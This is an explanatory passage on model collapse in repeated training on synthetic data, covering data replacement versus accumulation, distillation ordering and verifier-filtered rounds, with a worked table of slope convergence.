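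The result depends heavily on discarding the old data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes later criticism that severe collapse requires strong assumptions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the data each round and adding the new data to all the earlier data. The experiments trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose every round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

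The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the team ran another version in which each round used an equally large dataset made entirely of new synthetic text. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the original data matter for more than their quantity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed starting point protected the models, not human authorship.

In linear regression, when new data replace the old, each round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit, like 1 + 1 + 1 + … When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the added errors shrink, like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. Accumulation limits the harm but doesn't by itself improve the model. In the team's experiments with images of faces, quality still fell slowly.

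In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that simply mixing teacher-written and human-written examples can hurt performance. On specialised tasks with little human data, they got consistent gains by training on the teacher's examples before the human ones.

Repeated rounds can improve a model only if something adds information. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied rounds in which a verifier filters each new dataset. In their linear model, the verifier has its own estimate of the true relationship and accepts examples that fit that estimate closely enough. They prove that the student converges to the verifier's estimate if later rounds have enough accepted data. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

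This can produce early gains that later reverse. Suppose the true slope is 2, the first teacher's slope is 2.3, and the verifier's estimate is 1.8. If each round halves the student's distance from the verifier, the results are as follows:

| Round | Slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.30 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0.019 |
| After many rounds | 1.80 | 0.040 |

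The first round produces the best student. Students from later rounds are still better than the original teacher, but a teacher that had started at 1.95 would have ended up worse.

Yi and colleagues saw both improvement and decline in experiments with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output for each digit that a verifier model rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, progress stopped early or quality got worse.

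They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. Scores rose and then levelled off when the filter selected the summaries closest to human-written ones, but showed no clear improvement without a filter. Both successes relied on verifiers that had much more information than the model they checked. A developer whose verifier is only slightly better than the teacher can expect fewer useful rounds, and needs a separate set of true answers to see when to stop.
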